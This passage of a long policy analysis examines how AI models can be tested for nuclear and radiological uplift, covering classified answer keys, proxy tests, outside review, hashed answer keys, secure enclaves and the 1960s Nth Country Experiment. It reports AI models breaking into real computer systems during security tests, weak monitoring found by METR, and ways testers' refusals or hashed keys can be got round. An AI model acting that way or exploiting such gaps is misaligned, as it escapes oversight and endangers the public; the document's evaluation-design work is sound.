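| Obtaining weapons-usable material | Much about which countries have it and how security works in general; little about protection at particular sites | Operators, regulators and governments; for production, the states that enrich uranium or separate plutonium |
| Designing a nuclear explosive | Basic physics and general descriptions, plus unofficial accounts of doubtful accuracy | Weapons laboratories in nuclear-armed states |
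| Sabotaging a facility | Much about civil plants, from licensing, environmental and court documents | Operators and regulators, who protect security plans and known weaknesses |
| Obtaining a radioactive source | Most of what there is to know about types, uses and licensing rules; less about protection at particular sites | Licence holders and regulators |
| Making a radiological device | Most of the relevant physics and health science, and official accounts of likely effects | Governments, for detailed assessments of particular threats |

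Weapons laboratories are the main holders of the missing knowledge about weapon design, but not about other routes such as theft. The National Academies count 22 countries with weapons-usable material, each with its own sites and security rules. A weapon designer at Los Alamos has no special reason to know how a research institute abroad organises its guards. The NNSA knows more about this than its weapons work would suggest, because it long ran a programme to improve the protection and tracking of nuclear material. But no single agency has all the knowledge needed to check a model's answers about theft, so a clearance would not supply it for most of the world's sites.

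For sabotage, testers have plenty of public material about nuclear plants but few attacks to learn from. The National Academies found that insiders have sabotaged nuclear facilities, though rarely. In August 2014, for example, sabotage caused an automatic shutdown at the Doel 4 reactor in Belgium, and nobody has identified who did it. Attempted cyberattacks on nuclear facilities are becoming more common. In the few successful ones that have become public, intruders mostly took employee records, corporate data and non-sensitive technical data, and a few ransomware attacks temporarily disabled monitoring systems without releasing radiation. Testers can learn from these cases how attackers have behaved, but the cases are weak evidence of how often an attacker with a better model would succeed.

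### Why secrecy matters less for radiological devices

A radiological device works without a nuclear explosion, so most nuclear weapon secrets are irrelevant to it. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Dirty Bombs* says that building one takes little more expertise than building a conventional bomb, and that the hardest part is getting the radioactive material. The National Academies also found the technical barriers much lower than for a nuclear device. The radioactive material is easier to obtain than the material for a nuclear device, because hospitals, factories and researchers use radioactive sources all over the world, and some owners have abandoned theirs.

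US agencies discuss dirty bombs openly. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Dirty Bombs* explains that most would not release enough radiation to kill people or make them seriously ill. The conventional explosive would do more direct harm, while contamination could cause panic and require a costly clean-up. The guide also lists what determines the health effects, such as the type of radiation, the dose and the length of exposure. The Congressional Research Service's *Dirty Bombs*, written for members of Congress and available to the public, covers the technical background, prevention and response. The National Academies refer countries to the International Atomic Energy Agency's guidance on controlling radioactive sources.

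A grader can therefore check most of what a model writes about these devices against open science. A hospital physicist can notice, for example, if a model overstates a radiation dose by a factor of a hundred. The legal position is easier too, because the sources in hospitals and factories are mostly neither plutonium nor enriched uranium, so the rules on producing those materials do not apply. Officials could still classify an assessment of a particular threat, and they have good reason to protect details of where strong sources are and how their owners guard them. The NRC and the states that share its work oversee more than 22,000 licences for radioactive material. The vast majority of that material would be of no use in a dirty bomb, so information that identifies the licences covering the rest is worth protecting.

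A model trained on public text can learn more about radiation sources than about warheads. The same public information helps outsiders grade radiological plans, so the pathway they can grade best may also be one where models can offer more help. This fits the study by Gupta and colleagues, in which only the radiological plans showed material uplift. The researchers got that result without classified design data, and Amazon acted on it before releasing the model more widely. So far, this is the best evidence that an open test can find a problem and lead a developer to fix it.

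The graders' estimates in that study deserve some caution, however. On average, they gave the model-assisted radiological plans at least a 21% chance of achieving mass harm, against a benchmark of 2%. The benchmark came from a database of 42 past radiological plots in which the plotters apparently meant to release an agent. Three of the plots led to use of an agent, one caused 50 casualties, and none caused 100. The plans in the study were meant to expose at least 100 people to dangerous radiation, which may be easier than causing 100 casualties, but 21% still looks high for a lone amateur with $7,500. Graders can use open physics to check a plan's technical claims, but it helps them much less in predicting whether a real person would carry the plan out.

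### What the threshold framework tests

In July 2026, Gupta and colleagues published their framework for studying uplift in all four CBRN fields. The nuclear part formally covers weapons that release energy through fission or fusion, and the general rule is that an attack should be capable of causing at least 100 casualties.

In the experiment's radiological task, the researchers specified a target and a radioactive material, and participants planned the rest of the attack, from acquiring the material to deploying it. The nuclear task covered only acquiring and moving the material. Participants played a smuggler with apocalyptic beliefs who had $75,000 and needed to cross an international border. The researchers could not score these plans for casualties because the scenario did not include building or using a weapon. None of the scenarios involved sabotage of a nuclear facility.

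The framework therefore covers radiological attacks fairly thoroughly, but in practice its nuclear test covers only theft and smuggling. That focus is sensible if theft is the main obstacle for terrorists. The researchers also argue that operational help matters more than technical help in a smuggling scenario. But the study has no evidence on weapon design or sabotage, so a developer who reported "no nuclear uplift" would be claiming too much. It would be more accurate to report that the model did not materially help novices plan to steal and move nuclear material.

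### Ruling a model out with an easier test

Open tests can still provide some evidence about whether a model can help with weapon design. The reasoning is the same as that behind the U.S. AI Safety Institute's advice to choose easy proxies. If every model that can do a secret task can also do an easier public one, then a model that fails the public task can't do the secret one. Testers can conclude this without knowing any secret answers. OpenAI's unclassified nuclear question sets can be used this way.

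The result of an open test changes the probability that a model could do the secret task. Suppose a tester initially puts that probability at 10%, and that a capable model would pass the open test 95% of the time and an incapable one 40% of the time. If the model fails, the probability that it is capable falls below 1%, so a failure is strong evidence of safety. If it passes, the probability rises only to about 21%, so the model is still more likely incapable than capable.

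If models improved so much that even an incapable one passed 95% of the time, and a capable one 99%, a pass would raise the tester's estimate that a model is capable only from 10% to about 10.4%. A failure would still be reassuring, but the tester would rarely see one.

Gupta and colleagues had this problem in all four fields. Their framework includes two preliminary measures of the instruction the model gives people. In each field, at least 96% of the model-assisted plans involved some technical instruction from the model, above the threshold of 70%. The plans also passed the 10% threshold for expert-level ratings in every field. The researchers concluded that expert-level instruction is now a basic ability of such models and does not distinguish the dangerous ones. They therefore could not use these measures to rule out that the model was dangerous in any field, and needed the comparison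 with people who had only a search engine.

Choosing a harder proxy only partly solves the problem. An uncleared tester can be confident that undergraduate nuclear physics is easier than designing a weapon, but a strong model will pass an undergraduate exam. A test closer to weapon design would distinguish better between strong models. But the closer it gets, the harder it is for an uncleared tester to know whether it is still easier than the real task, and the more likely its questions are to touch on classified subjects.

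Failing a proxy test can also be misleading. A model may refuse a question it could answer, so testers need a version with its refusals removed. Models also have uneven skills. One that had memorised a leaked document might answer a secret question correctly and still fail an easier calculation, and the method depends on this not happening. Testers can reduce this risk by using several different proxies and ruling a model out only if it fails most of them.

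Passing an open test is weak evidence of danger. Gupta and colleagues' review of earlier work lists a 2026 study in which novices with AI help were about four times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks, and a laboratory trial with 153 novices in which AI made no significant difference to the main outcome. A person may understand written instructions and still fail to carry them out in a laboratory. The trial used models from mid-2025, which are well behind today's, and nobody has published an equivalent for nuclear material. Still, the two results show that a test score can be a poor guide to practical success. A developer who treated every pass as a danger sign would restrict a great deal of ordinary science for little benefit.

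### Secrets at the sites

The Forum's plan to avoid classified information is difficult because, as the Forum itself points out, much of the critical information about security at nuclear sites is also sensitive or classified. A developer who assesses theft risks instead of weapon design mostly avoids the Restricted Data rules, but then needs secrets that belong to operators and regulators. If a model describes a supposed weakness at a real plant, an uncleared tester can't tell whether it exists, and the operator has good reason not to confirm it.

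Testers could get round this by inventing a facility. They would write its public documents, decide on its weaknesses and hide some of them, then see whether people with a model find more of them than people without one. The answer key would contain no real site's secrets. Someone with experience of real plants would have to make the invented one realistic, and testers would have to assume that success against it carries over to real sites. But the method would answer the question the workshops left open, about how much the newest models add to older search tools.

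Operators could also do the testing. The Forum suggests that it may be more useful to test and strengthen security at nuclear facilities than to concentrate on what models can do. An operator that already knows its site's weaknesses could give its security staff a model and see what they find, without showing the results to an AI company. Case Lackner and Kara think that operators and regulators can assess some of the risks to their own sites, but need developers to explain what current models can do. They also expect the nuclear security community to do most of the work of reducing the risk, because sites differ too much, and are often too secretive, for developers to block every route to misuse, and because people can easily remove the safeguards from models with downloadable weights.

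That conclusion is convenient for the AI companies behind the Forum because it moves much of the work to someone else. It is still probably right about site security, since an AI developer can't repair a site's weak fence. But an operator's test covers one site and one model at one time, so a developer can't learn from it whether a new model is safe to release to the public.

### State programmes

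The argument from scarce material applies to terrorists and is much weaker for governments. A state can build plants to make its own material, although this takes a large investment and inspectors may notice. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, explain that monitoring has long concentrated on material production because it needs large facilities or gives off detectable traces. Turning the material into a weapon can be done in small laboratories, which are hard to detect. A model that helped with this stage would help with the part of a programme that inspectors are least likely to catch.

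Allison and Herzog also argue that AI could replace some of the tacit knowledge of experienced weapons engineers, the practical skills that people rarely write down. It might also help a state with enrichment or reprocessing, which would weaken the material bottleneck. They explore these possibilities in a simulation that compares a state's ability to hide a programme with the world's ability to detect one. They start detection at 50 and concealment at 20 on an abstract scale, to reflect the common view that detection is ahead, and then vary how fast each improves. They call the model a way to structure the analysis, and its results depend on growth rates that nobody has measured.

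They also discuss the scholar Alexander Montgomery's more sceptical view that states may struggle to absorb new technologies into nuclear programmes, as they often have in the past. They reply that general-purpose AI is easier to adopt than specialised hardware because most countries already have people who know how to use it. Both arguments are plausible, but experience with earlier nuclear technologies supports Montgomery's. No public evidence shows how much a language model has sped up a state's weapons programme.

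Open methods would struggle to produce that evidence. The answers that would matter most to a state concern enrichment and weapon design, and US officials presume that most of the important details in these areas are secret. Open studies also test the wrong people. Gupta and colleagues excluded anyone with substantial training, partly because they assume that skilled people can already plan or carry out an attack without a model. That assumption may be reasonable for some chemical attacks, but it is doubtful for nuclear weapons, since a trained physicist who has never worked on one still has much to learn. An open study could recruit such physicists and measure how much a model speeds up their work on unclassified engineering problems. But to judge how far that progress would carry over to a weapon, its graders would need to know which problems hold real programmes back.

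## The case that outsiders must be able to check the verdict, and ways they could

The first two positions are about who can grade a model's answers, while the third is about who can find the tester's mistakes. Its supporters accept that a weapons scientist with the secret answer key may grade every answer correctly. But the verdict also depends on which questions the tester asked, how hard the tester tried to get good answers, and what score counts as dangerous. A tester who gets any of these wrong can still clear a dangerous model, and nobody outside will notice if the whole assessment is secret.

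An outsider who knows nothing about a test can't tell how much a pass should reassure them. Suppose, using invented figures, that outsiders put the chance that a new model is dangerous at 10%, and an agency then announces that the model has passed a test that wrongly fails one safe model in ten. If the test catches 95% of dangerous models, the chance that this one is dangerous falls to about 0.6%. If it catches only half of them, because of a thin set of questions and half-hearted prompting, the chance falls only to about 6%. The announcement is the same in both cases. The agency may not know which figure is right either, if nobody has tried to find fault with its work.

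A secret verdict still has some value, since even the weaker test cut the risk nearly in half. But a verdict that a model is safe needs outside checking more than a verdict that it is dangerous. A developer has good reason to complain if its model is wrongly called dangerous, because it must pay for safeguards it doesn't need. It has no such reason if the model is wrongly called safe, since the public bears the risk of that error.

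Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks talk of auditing is premature because AI companies don't yet make standardised claims that an auditor could cleanly verify. Cotra is writing about the danger that people lose control of AI, which researchers have no settled methods for measuring. Nuclear uplift is somewhat easier to assess, because testers can at least say what the harm is and who might cause it, but there is no agreed method for that either. A reviewer could certify that the NNSA had followed its own procedure without being able to say whether the procedure was any good. Researchers can settle that only by debating methods, and most of the people who know about experimental design and statistics have no clearance.

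### Which parts of a test have to stay secret

Most of the choices that can spoil an assessment have nothing to do with weapons.

| Part of the assessment | Mistake an outsider might catch | Would publishing it expose secrets? |
|---|---|---|
| Answer key | Wrong reference answers | Yes, for detailed questions about weapons |
| Questions | Whole subjects missing | Often, though a broad list of subjects usually would not |
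| Sample size | Too few questions or participants to detect an effect | No |
| Prompting effort | Too few attempts, or refusals left in place | Not for the number of attempts and hours; working ways round the safeguards are another matter |
| Model version | A test of an older or weaker model than the one on sale | No |
| Grader agreement | Graders who apply different standards | Not as an overall figure |
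| Decision rule | A threshold set too high, or chosen after the results came in | Not if it is a score; perhaps if it names technical steps |

Sample size is the easiest of these to check. Suppose an agency reports that none of a model's answers would have helped a bomb-maker. If it asked 20 questions, the true rate of helpful answers could still be as high as 14%, by the usual 95% standard. If it asked 300, the rate is probably no more than 1%. A statistician needs only the number of questions to see the difference. (The calculation treats the questions as a random sample of those a bomb-maker would ask, which only someone who has read them can judge.)

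Prompting effort matters just as much. A model that answers a hard question correctly 2% of the time will almost certainly fail if the tester asks once, but if the tester asks 100 times, there is an 87% chance of at least one correct answer. A real user might not recognise the right answer among 99 wrong ones, so one success in 100 is far from full ability. Still, an outsider can't interpret "the model could not answer" without knowing how many times the tester asked.

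Agreement between graders takes slightly more work. Suppose two graders agree on 90% of answers, and each marks 90% of them harmless. They would agree 82% of the time by chance alone. Statisticians correct for this with a measure called Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44

Perfect agreement would give a kappa of 1, so the 90% agreement is only a middling result. Anyone could calculate kappa from a few published totals. A high kappa wouldn't prove that the graders were right, because two people who trained at the same laboratory may make the same mistake.

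Outside reviewers have found flaws of this kind. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests frontier models, has reviewed several of the risk reports in which Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. In a review of the February 2026 report, METR (2026) raised problems with sample size, the granularity of the questions and the framing of a survey, and it didn't need a secret answer key to do so.

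Just preparing for an outside check can turn up mistakes. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its models had broken into real computer systems during security tests, and found three. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, staff found a set the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. They then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious.

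Nuclear secrecy is only one reason outsiders see so little. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a civilian agency, made agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for early access to their models. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, those agreements did not provide for public transparency about the testing either.

### How hidden evidence changed a reviewer's view

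Anthropic removes some passages from its published risk reports but has let METR read fuller versions. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the company's claim that, as of July 2026, its models were unlikely to cause catastrophic harm by pursuing aims nobody intended. Their best guess was that the company was right, mainly because the models were not capable enough to do such harm, and they gave much less credit to the safeguards and training. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

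Someone who read only the public report could therefore have reached the right verdict for the wrong reason. The reason matters because good monitoring might have kept working for the next model, but that model will be more capable, so a verdict based on limited capability may not hold. A nuclear assessment could mislead readers in the same way. "No material uplift" might mean that the model has little weapons knowledge, or that it has a lot but its refusals keep users from getting it. In the second case, the verdict holds only until someone gets around the refusals.

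The terms of access were not ideal, because Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it, and Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the company's internal report. They say that Anthropic made no redactions and that they changed none of their conclusions when it checked the text. But reviewers who see only what a company gives them will have trouble noticing if it gives them the wrong material.

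Two weeks later, METR published a review of another part of the same report, on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The report's public version put the speed-up at "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a consultant's commentary, reports that the private version had a central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is small, but "less than two" suggests a safer margin than "about two". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk had been low, but says the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

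METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on much more of Anthropic's private data, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the reviewers had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid speeding up its competitors. METR had kept the right to say whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether the assessment's findings depended on the missing material. It used that right to publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know how much they are taking on trust, though they still can't check the redacted evidence.

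A reviewer of a nuclear uplift test could publish the same kind of statement, but getting access would be harder. Anthropic owned the secrets it showed METR, whereas it has no authority to show anyone Restricted Data.

### What independent testers risk

A university team that wants to test AI models for nuclear uplift itself may find that good questions and accurate answers are both Restricted Data. Zhang and Henderson explain that the criminal penalties apply only to people who communicate, receive or tamper with such data intending to injure the United States, or with reason to believe that someone will use the data to injure it. An academic who wants safer models has no such intention, but "reason to believe" is a lower bar. On Zhang and Henderson's reading, the judge in the *Progressive* case over the hydrogen bomb article assumed the magazine had reason to believe this once the government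 had shown that the article could do harm.

They apply this reasoning to AI developers, whose public warnings about nuclear risk could become evidence against them, but it seems to fit independent testers at least as well. A paper on nuclear uplift normally opens by explaining why accurate answers would be dangerous, so its authors could hardly deny having considered the danger.

The government can also act without prosecuting anyone. The Attorney General may ask a court to stop a person who is "about to" violate the Act. The *Progressive* court granted a preliminary order of this kind, even though the writer had worked from interviews and public sources. A court could therefore block a team's paper shortly before publication. If the team asked the Energy Department to review a draft first, it might learn that the department considered the draft secret. If the team did publish, the no-comment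 policy would limit the corrections it could get.

Large developers can sort out such questions in private conversations with officials. Zhang and Henderson point out that smaller ones will need a clear procedure, and they want the government to tell developers when a model raises questions about nuclear secrets and how to evaluate such a model. Academics need the same guidance and have even fewer contacts in government. They may also have trouble with developers, whose automatic filters for weapons questions can't easily distinguish a tester from a bomb-maker.

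Outside academics still have plenty to study. They can measure how scores on harmless physics problems rise with the number of attempts, or how easily people remove a model's refusals. They can test models on radiation doses and on theft from invented facilities. They can also check whether proxy tests predict practical skill, which would help every tester, cleared or not. For riskier work, a team can publish its totals and method but keep the transcripts private. Other academics then can't repeat the grading, which is a smaller version of the problem with the NNSA's results.

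### Cleared reviewers from another institution

One remedy is to give a second group full access. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (October 2026), Mingyan Liu proposes this for a classified government test of models' hacking ability, which a June 2026 executive order created. The order lets the director of the National Security Agency set the standard and decide which models meet it. Liu objects that nobody outside has both the position and the expertise to catch errors. An agency that writes nuclear questions, grades the answers and interprets the result has the same weakness.

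Liu would have the Defense Department appoint federally funded research and development centres as third-party assessors. These are private or university-run organisations that do research for the government under long-term agreements with a sponsoring agency. Liu names four candidates:

- MITRE's National Security Engineering Center
- the Institute for Defense Analyses' Center for Communications and Computing
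- MIT Lincoln Laboratory
- Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute

They already have secure buildings and technical staff, and their agreements restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the companies whose models they would assess. The assessors would stand between the developers and the cleared federal agencies, which would still make the final decision, as they do in the government's programme for approving cloud services. Liu accepts that the extra step would take time and resources but considers this manageable.

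A nuclear version would need reviewers from outside Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia. Those labs are themselves federally funded research centres and have the obvious experts, but they would have done the testing. The outside reviewers would need access to Restricted Data, and the Energy Department would have to agree that their job required it. They could then read the questions and look for missing subjects, try their own prompts on the same model, and regrade a sample of answers without seeing the first grades. They would write a secret report for the agency and a short public statement about whether the test could support the verdict.

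This would leak very little, because the sensitive work stays in secure buildings. It would show that a second group with the same information had looked for mistakes and found no serious ones. The public would then have the word of two institutions instead of one, though both would depend on the government. *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda*, an earlier proposal from the Federation of American Scientists, praises these centres for both their independence and their alignment with government priorities. Such a centre would clearly be independent of AI companies, but its independence from its sponsor is less certain, so one that the Energy Department does not sponsor would be better placed to check the NNSA.

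Nobody has publicly reported a review like this of a nuclear test of an AI model. METR's reviews are the closest example involving AI companies. The National Academies' study of nuclear terrorism, which has a classified annex, is a precedent from the nuclear field.

### Publishing the method and keeping the answers

A second remedy takes almost no effort. Before the test, the agency publishes a plan stating the model version, the number of questions in each broad subject, the number of attempts, the tools the model may use and the score at which it will recommend action. Afterwards it publishes the verdict and any departures from the plan.

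If even the plan is sensitive, the agency can publish a cryptographic hash of it, which is a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a document. The same document always gives the same string, changing one letter gives a completely different one, and nobody can feasibly work out the text from the string. The agency should add some random characters to the plan before calculating the hash, so that nobody can test guesses about its contents. A cleared reviewer who later reads the plan can recalculate the hash and confirm that the agency didn't move the threshold after seeing the score. Outsiders learn that the agency fixed the threshold in advance, but not whether it was sensible.

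The agency could also publish evidence of how accurate its graders are. A cleared scientist could hide 50 correct and 50 subtly wrong answers among the model's answers, and the agency could then announce, for example, that the graders accepted 46 of the correct ones and rejected 41 of the wrong ones. A tester needs these two rates to estimate the true score from the measured one, and publishing them would not reveal which answers were correct. Someone could check elicitation in a similar way, by training a model to conceal a harmless skill and seeing whether the testers can draw it out.

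Gupta and colleagues published much of their method, so outsiders know that their nuclear test left out weapon design. A classified test could reveal as much about its scope by listing the subjects it left out, although an adversary would be interested in that list too.

### Hashed answer keys

Bricman (2023), in *Hashmarks*, proposed a way to publish a test that people can grade without seeing the answers. It borrows from password security. A well-run website stores only a hash of each user's password, and when someone logs in, it hashes what they typed and compares the two strings. Bricman would treat the correct answers like passwords:

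1. Several experts write questions with short, exact answers. They hash each answer together with its question, using a method that is deliberately slow, and send the results to an auditor.
2. The auditor sends each expert the other experts' questions. The experts answer those they are confident about and return hashes of their answers.
3. The auditor drops any question that too few experts answered or on which the hashes differ. The auditor can do this without ever seeing an answer in plain text.
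4. The auditor publishes the remaining questions with their hashed answers.
5. A developer puts the questions to a model, hashes its answers in the same way and counts the matches.

The developer learns the model's score, and learns a correct answer only if the model has already produced it. Outsiders can see how many questions there are and what they cover.

The scheme's main weakness is that an attacker can guess the answer. If the answer is yes or no, the attacker can hash both words and see which one matches. Slow hashing makes each guess take longer, and Bricman describes settings that limit one core of an ordinary processor to about one guess a minute. That is a good defence when the answer is an obscure name. But many answers in physics are numbers, and a number to three significant figures has only 900 possible values within each power of ten. If the attacker can narrow the answer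 to five powers of ten, that leaves 4,500 guesses, which would take about three days on one core or under five minutes on a thousand rented cores.

More precise answers would be harder for an attacker to guess, but the experts would disagree about the last digit, and answers that differ by one digit have unrelated hashes. Rounding would help the experts agree, but it would also make the answers easier to guess. Bricman says the questions should have answers that are obscure yet unambiguous, a requirement that a chemical name meets much better than a measured quantity does.

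An attacker can also use a weak model to choose the guesses. Suppose the model rarely gets the answer right first time, but the right answer is somewhere among its 100 most likely ones. The hashed key lets the attacker find out which one is right in 100 minutes. The published test would then itself provide uplift, by confirming secrets to anyone who guessed them. Bricman concedes that the scheme's only defences against this are slow hashing and including the question in each hash. These are meant to make the attack expensive enough that people look elsewhere, which may work against amateurs, but a state with a weapons programme could easily afford it.

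The questions also stay readable, and a good list of nuclear questions may itself be secret. Bricman suggests mixing in less sensitive questions, but this makes the score harder to interpret. If only 10% of the questions matter, a model could score 90% while missing all the important ones, or score 10% by getting only those right. The basic scheme also doesn't stop a developer from running the test in private and lying about the result.

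The paper includes no test of the method on an actual model. For weapon physics, the guessing problem seems to make the method nearly unworkable. It is more likely to work when the answers are long and exact and the questions are safe to publish.

### Hiding the model and the test from each other

Another difficulty is that developers don't want to hand over their model's weights and testers don't want to hand over their questions. A secure enclave could solve this. It is a protected part of a computer chip that keeps data encrypted so that even the machine's owner can't read it. The two sides agree on a program to run the test, and both read its code. They load it into the enclave, and the chip issues a signed statement identifying the program that is running. Once both sides have checked the statement, the developer sends the encrypted weights and the tester sends the encrypted questions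 and answer key. The program decrypts them inside the enclave, runs the test, releases the agreed result and erases the rest.

The signed statement is evidence that this program produced the score. It doesn't show whether the questions were good or whether the developer supplied the right model. The score also reveals a little information, particularly if the developer can repeat the test, so the program should release only a pass or fail and limit the number of runs. Both sides have to trust the chip's maker, and researchers have repeatedly extracted secrets from enclaves by measuring signals such as timing and power use. Grading also has to be automatic, which rules out having a panel of weapons scientists read long answers.

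OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, has piloted this approach with Anthropic and Britain's AI safety institute, using an old public model and harmless biology questions as stand-ins. The pilot showed that the technology works. Using it for Restricted Data would require the Energy Department to trust an enclave with weapons secrets, and the department would probably insist on keeping the machine in its own building. The enclave would then mainly protect the developer's weights from the government.

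### What testers can borrow from warhead inspectors

Arms control negotiators have dealt with a similar problem for decades. If a country promises to dismantle its warheads, inspectors need to know that the objects it hands over are real. But a scan good enough to expose a fake would also reveal the design. In 2014, Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a solution in *Nature* based on zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method for convincing someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

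The inspectors start with a reference warhead that they have good reason to think is genuine, for example because they picked it from a deployed missile themselves, and check whether other objects match it. A machine sends neutrons through each object to a bank of detectors, and the pattern of counts would normally reveal what is inside. To prevent this, the owner secretly loads each detector beforehand with a starting count, chosen so that a genuine warhead would bring every detector to the same total. Suppose a genuine warhead would let 300 neutrons reach one detector and 700 reach another. The owner loads the first with 700 and the second with 300, and both finish at 1,000. Apart from random variation, the inspectors could have predicted this result without measuring anything. A fake that let 500 neutrons reach the first detector would bring its total to 1,200 instead of 1,000.

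The owner could cheat by loading the detectors to suit a fake. To prevent this, the owner prepares two sets of detectors, and the inspectors choose at random which to use on the reference warhead and which on the object under inspection. A set prepared for the fake has an even chance of ending up on the real warhead, where it would show a mismatch. Cheating would go undetected half the time in one round and about once in a thousand times over ten rounds. The 2014 proposal relied on simulations, and a later laboratory experiment used metal cubes in place of warheads.

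The method works because the inspectors only need to know whether two things are the same. Part of an AI assessment raises the same kind of question, because outsiders want to know whether the model the agency tested is the one the public is using. A developer could prove this without revealing the weights. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), written with several academic cryptographers, describes a system called FlashProve. The provider commits to a particular model, then attaches to each reply a mathematical proof that this model produced it. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports that the proofs multiply the computation required by 70 to 95. That is far too much for everyday use but may be tolerable for an assessment, since proving 1,000 test answers would take about as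 much computation as generating 70,000 to 95,000 ordinary ones.

Bricman speculated in 2023 that such proofs might one day stop developers from misreporting their scores. For a complete chain, the tester would also have to prove that grading those replies against an answer key fixed in advance gave the announced result. This is feasible for short answers that a program can mark, but it would not help with expert judgement of a long plan, which no program can reduce to a calculation that both sides accept.

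The comparison with warheads does not extend to the verdict, because inspectors have a genuine warhead to compare with, but testers have no reference model that everyone accepts as safe. A proof can establish that the agency tested the right model and added up the scores correctly, but not that it asked the right questions. A secret test is most likely to go wrong in its choice of questions, so somebody still has to read them.

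### The price of letting people look

Officials who oppose disclosure reply that each published detail may help an adversary. The best argument for this comes from Tech Policy Press, which says of the government's hacking test that secrecy keeps adversaries from working out which attacks the government can detect. A list of the subjects covered in a test of AI nuclear knowledge would likewise show which subjects nobody had tested. Small disclosures can also reveal a secret when combined, and an agency can't take one back after discovering that it supplied the missing piece of information.

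The objection is strong for questions and transcripts but weak for most other information about a test. Knowing that a test had 300 questions, or that two graders had a kappa of 0.44, doesn't help anyone build a bomb. Verdicts are a harder case, because announcing that a particular model gives dangerous help tells people which model to use. If the model runs on the company's own servers, the company can fix it before publishing, much as Amazon did with its radiological result, but waiting doesn't help if people have already downloaded the weights.

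Too much secrecy can also defeat the purpose of the test. Tech Policy Press notes that developers without clearances might not learn how their own models had scored. They would then be unable to fix the faults the test found. Agencies can avoid this problem by writing a less sensitive version of what they know, as the NNSA did with its list of risk indicators.

Each reviewer adds risk, because it gives thieves another target. METR (2026) reports that in March 2026 attackers stole one of its digital keys and used it to run up a large bill on public models. In May, other attackers probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through an access point METR had left exposed by mistake. METR believes they got nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near-misses and spent more on security. An organisation holding nuclear test questions would attract more capable attackers.

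Another objection is that cleared reviewers come from a small community and may make the same mistakes. People who know weapon physics have mostly worked at the same few laboratories, often with each other. Suppose each of two reviewers has a 20% chance of missing a serious flaw. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss it 4% of the time. If they learned the same habits from the same teachers, that figure could be close to 20%, and the second reviewer would catch almost nothing the first missed.

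Reviewers also have to keep working with the organisations they review. METR admits in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, that its need for good relations with the companies affected which redactions it contested. A weapons scientist whose clearance, funding and next job depend on the Energy Department has at least as much reason to avoid a dispute with it.

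The agency could reduce both problems by splitting the review. Checking the answer key requires a weapons scientist, but checking the sample size, the prompting and the decision rule requires a statistician and someone good at getting models to perform. These last two can come from outside the weapons community, and much of their work would require only the totals and the plan.

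## What past experiments show about uncleared designers and graders

Whether assessing AI uplift requires cleared experts depends partly on whether people without classified information can produce accurate information about weapons, and whether they can tell that it is accurate. A laboratory experiment in the 1960s and a court case in 1979 provide some evidence on both questions.

### Three physicists and a library

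In May 1964, the weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, began the Nth Country Experiment, named for whichever country might get the bomb next. According to *Summary Report of the Nth Country Experiment* (Frank, 1967), the laboratory wanted to find out whether a few capable physicists who knew nothing about nuclear weapons could produce a credible design from unclassified sources.

David Dobson and David Pipkorn had just finished their doctorates and worked on the project half-time. Robert Selden, an Army research associate with a new doctorate, joined them full-time in March 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. Their theses were on atomic physics, solids under high pressure and liquid helium, and Dobson had never taken a course in nuclear physics. They were still an unusually able team. The National Security Archive (2025), a research institute that publishes declassified documents,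 reports that Frank suggested not just any three physicists could have done the job. He placed these three in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates.

They could read anything unclassified and ask the laboratory for literature searches and computer calculations. Any design they wrote down would be Restricted Data, so the laboratory gave them Q clearances, which allowed them to hold weapons secrets, but it did not share its own secrets with them.

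The work took about three person-years over two and a half years. Almost half of that time went into the final report and other documents, according to *Postshot Activities of the Nth Country Experiment* (Dobson, Selden and Frank, 1969). The ground rules also let the designers assume they could have any material in any shape, so they never had to obtain plutonium or work with it.

### How laboratory staff answered

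At Livermore, a committee of senior staff stood in for the colleagues who would have run experiments for a real country's designers. The physicists described in writing the experiment or calculation they wanted, and the committee wrote back with a result. After one hypothetical test of an explosive component, for example, the physicists adopted the component with small changes. They received the results of computer calculations but not the programs.

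Everything had to be in writing because a weapons scientist might reveal something in person with a raised eyebrow. Staff also answered only what the physicists asked. Frank compared them to a New Englander who, when asked whether a road goes to Boston, says yes without mentioning that the traveller is heading the wrong way.

This feedback makes the experiment harder to interpret. The committee may have simply stood in for ordinary experiments without giving away secrets, since a government with its own explosives range could have learned much the same from real tests, and the rules limited the support staff to techniques in the open literature. But weapons scientists decided how the hypothetical tests turned out, and censors have since removed most of the exchanges, so outsiders can't judge how much the answers depended on the staff's classified experience.

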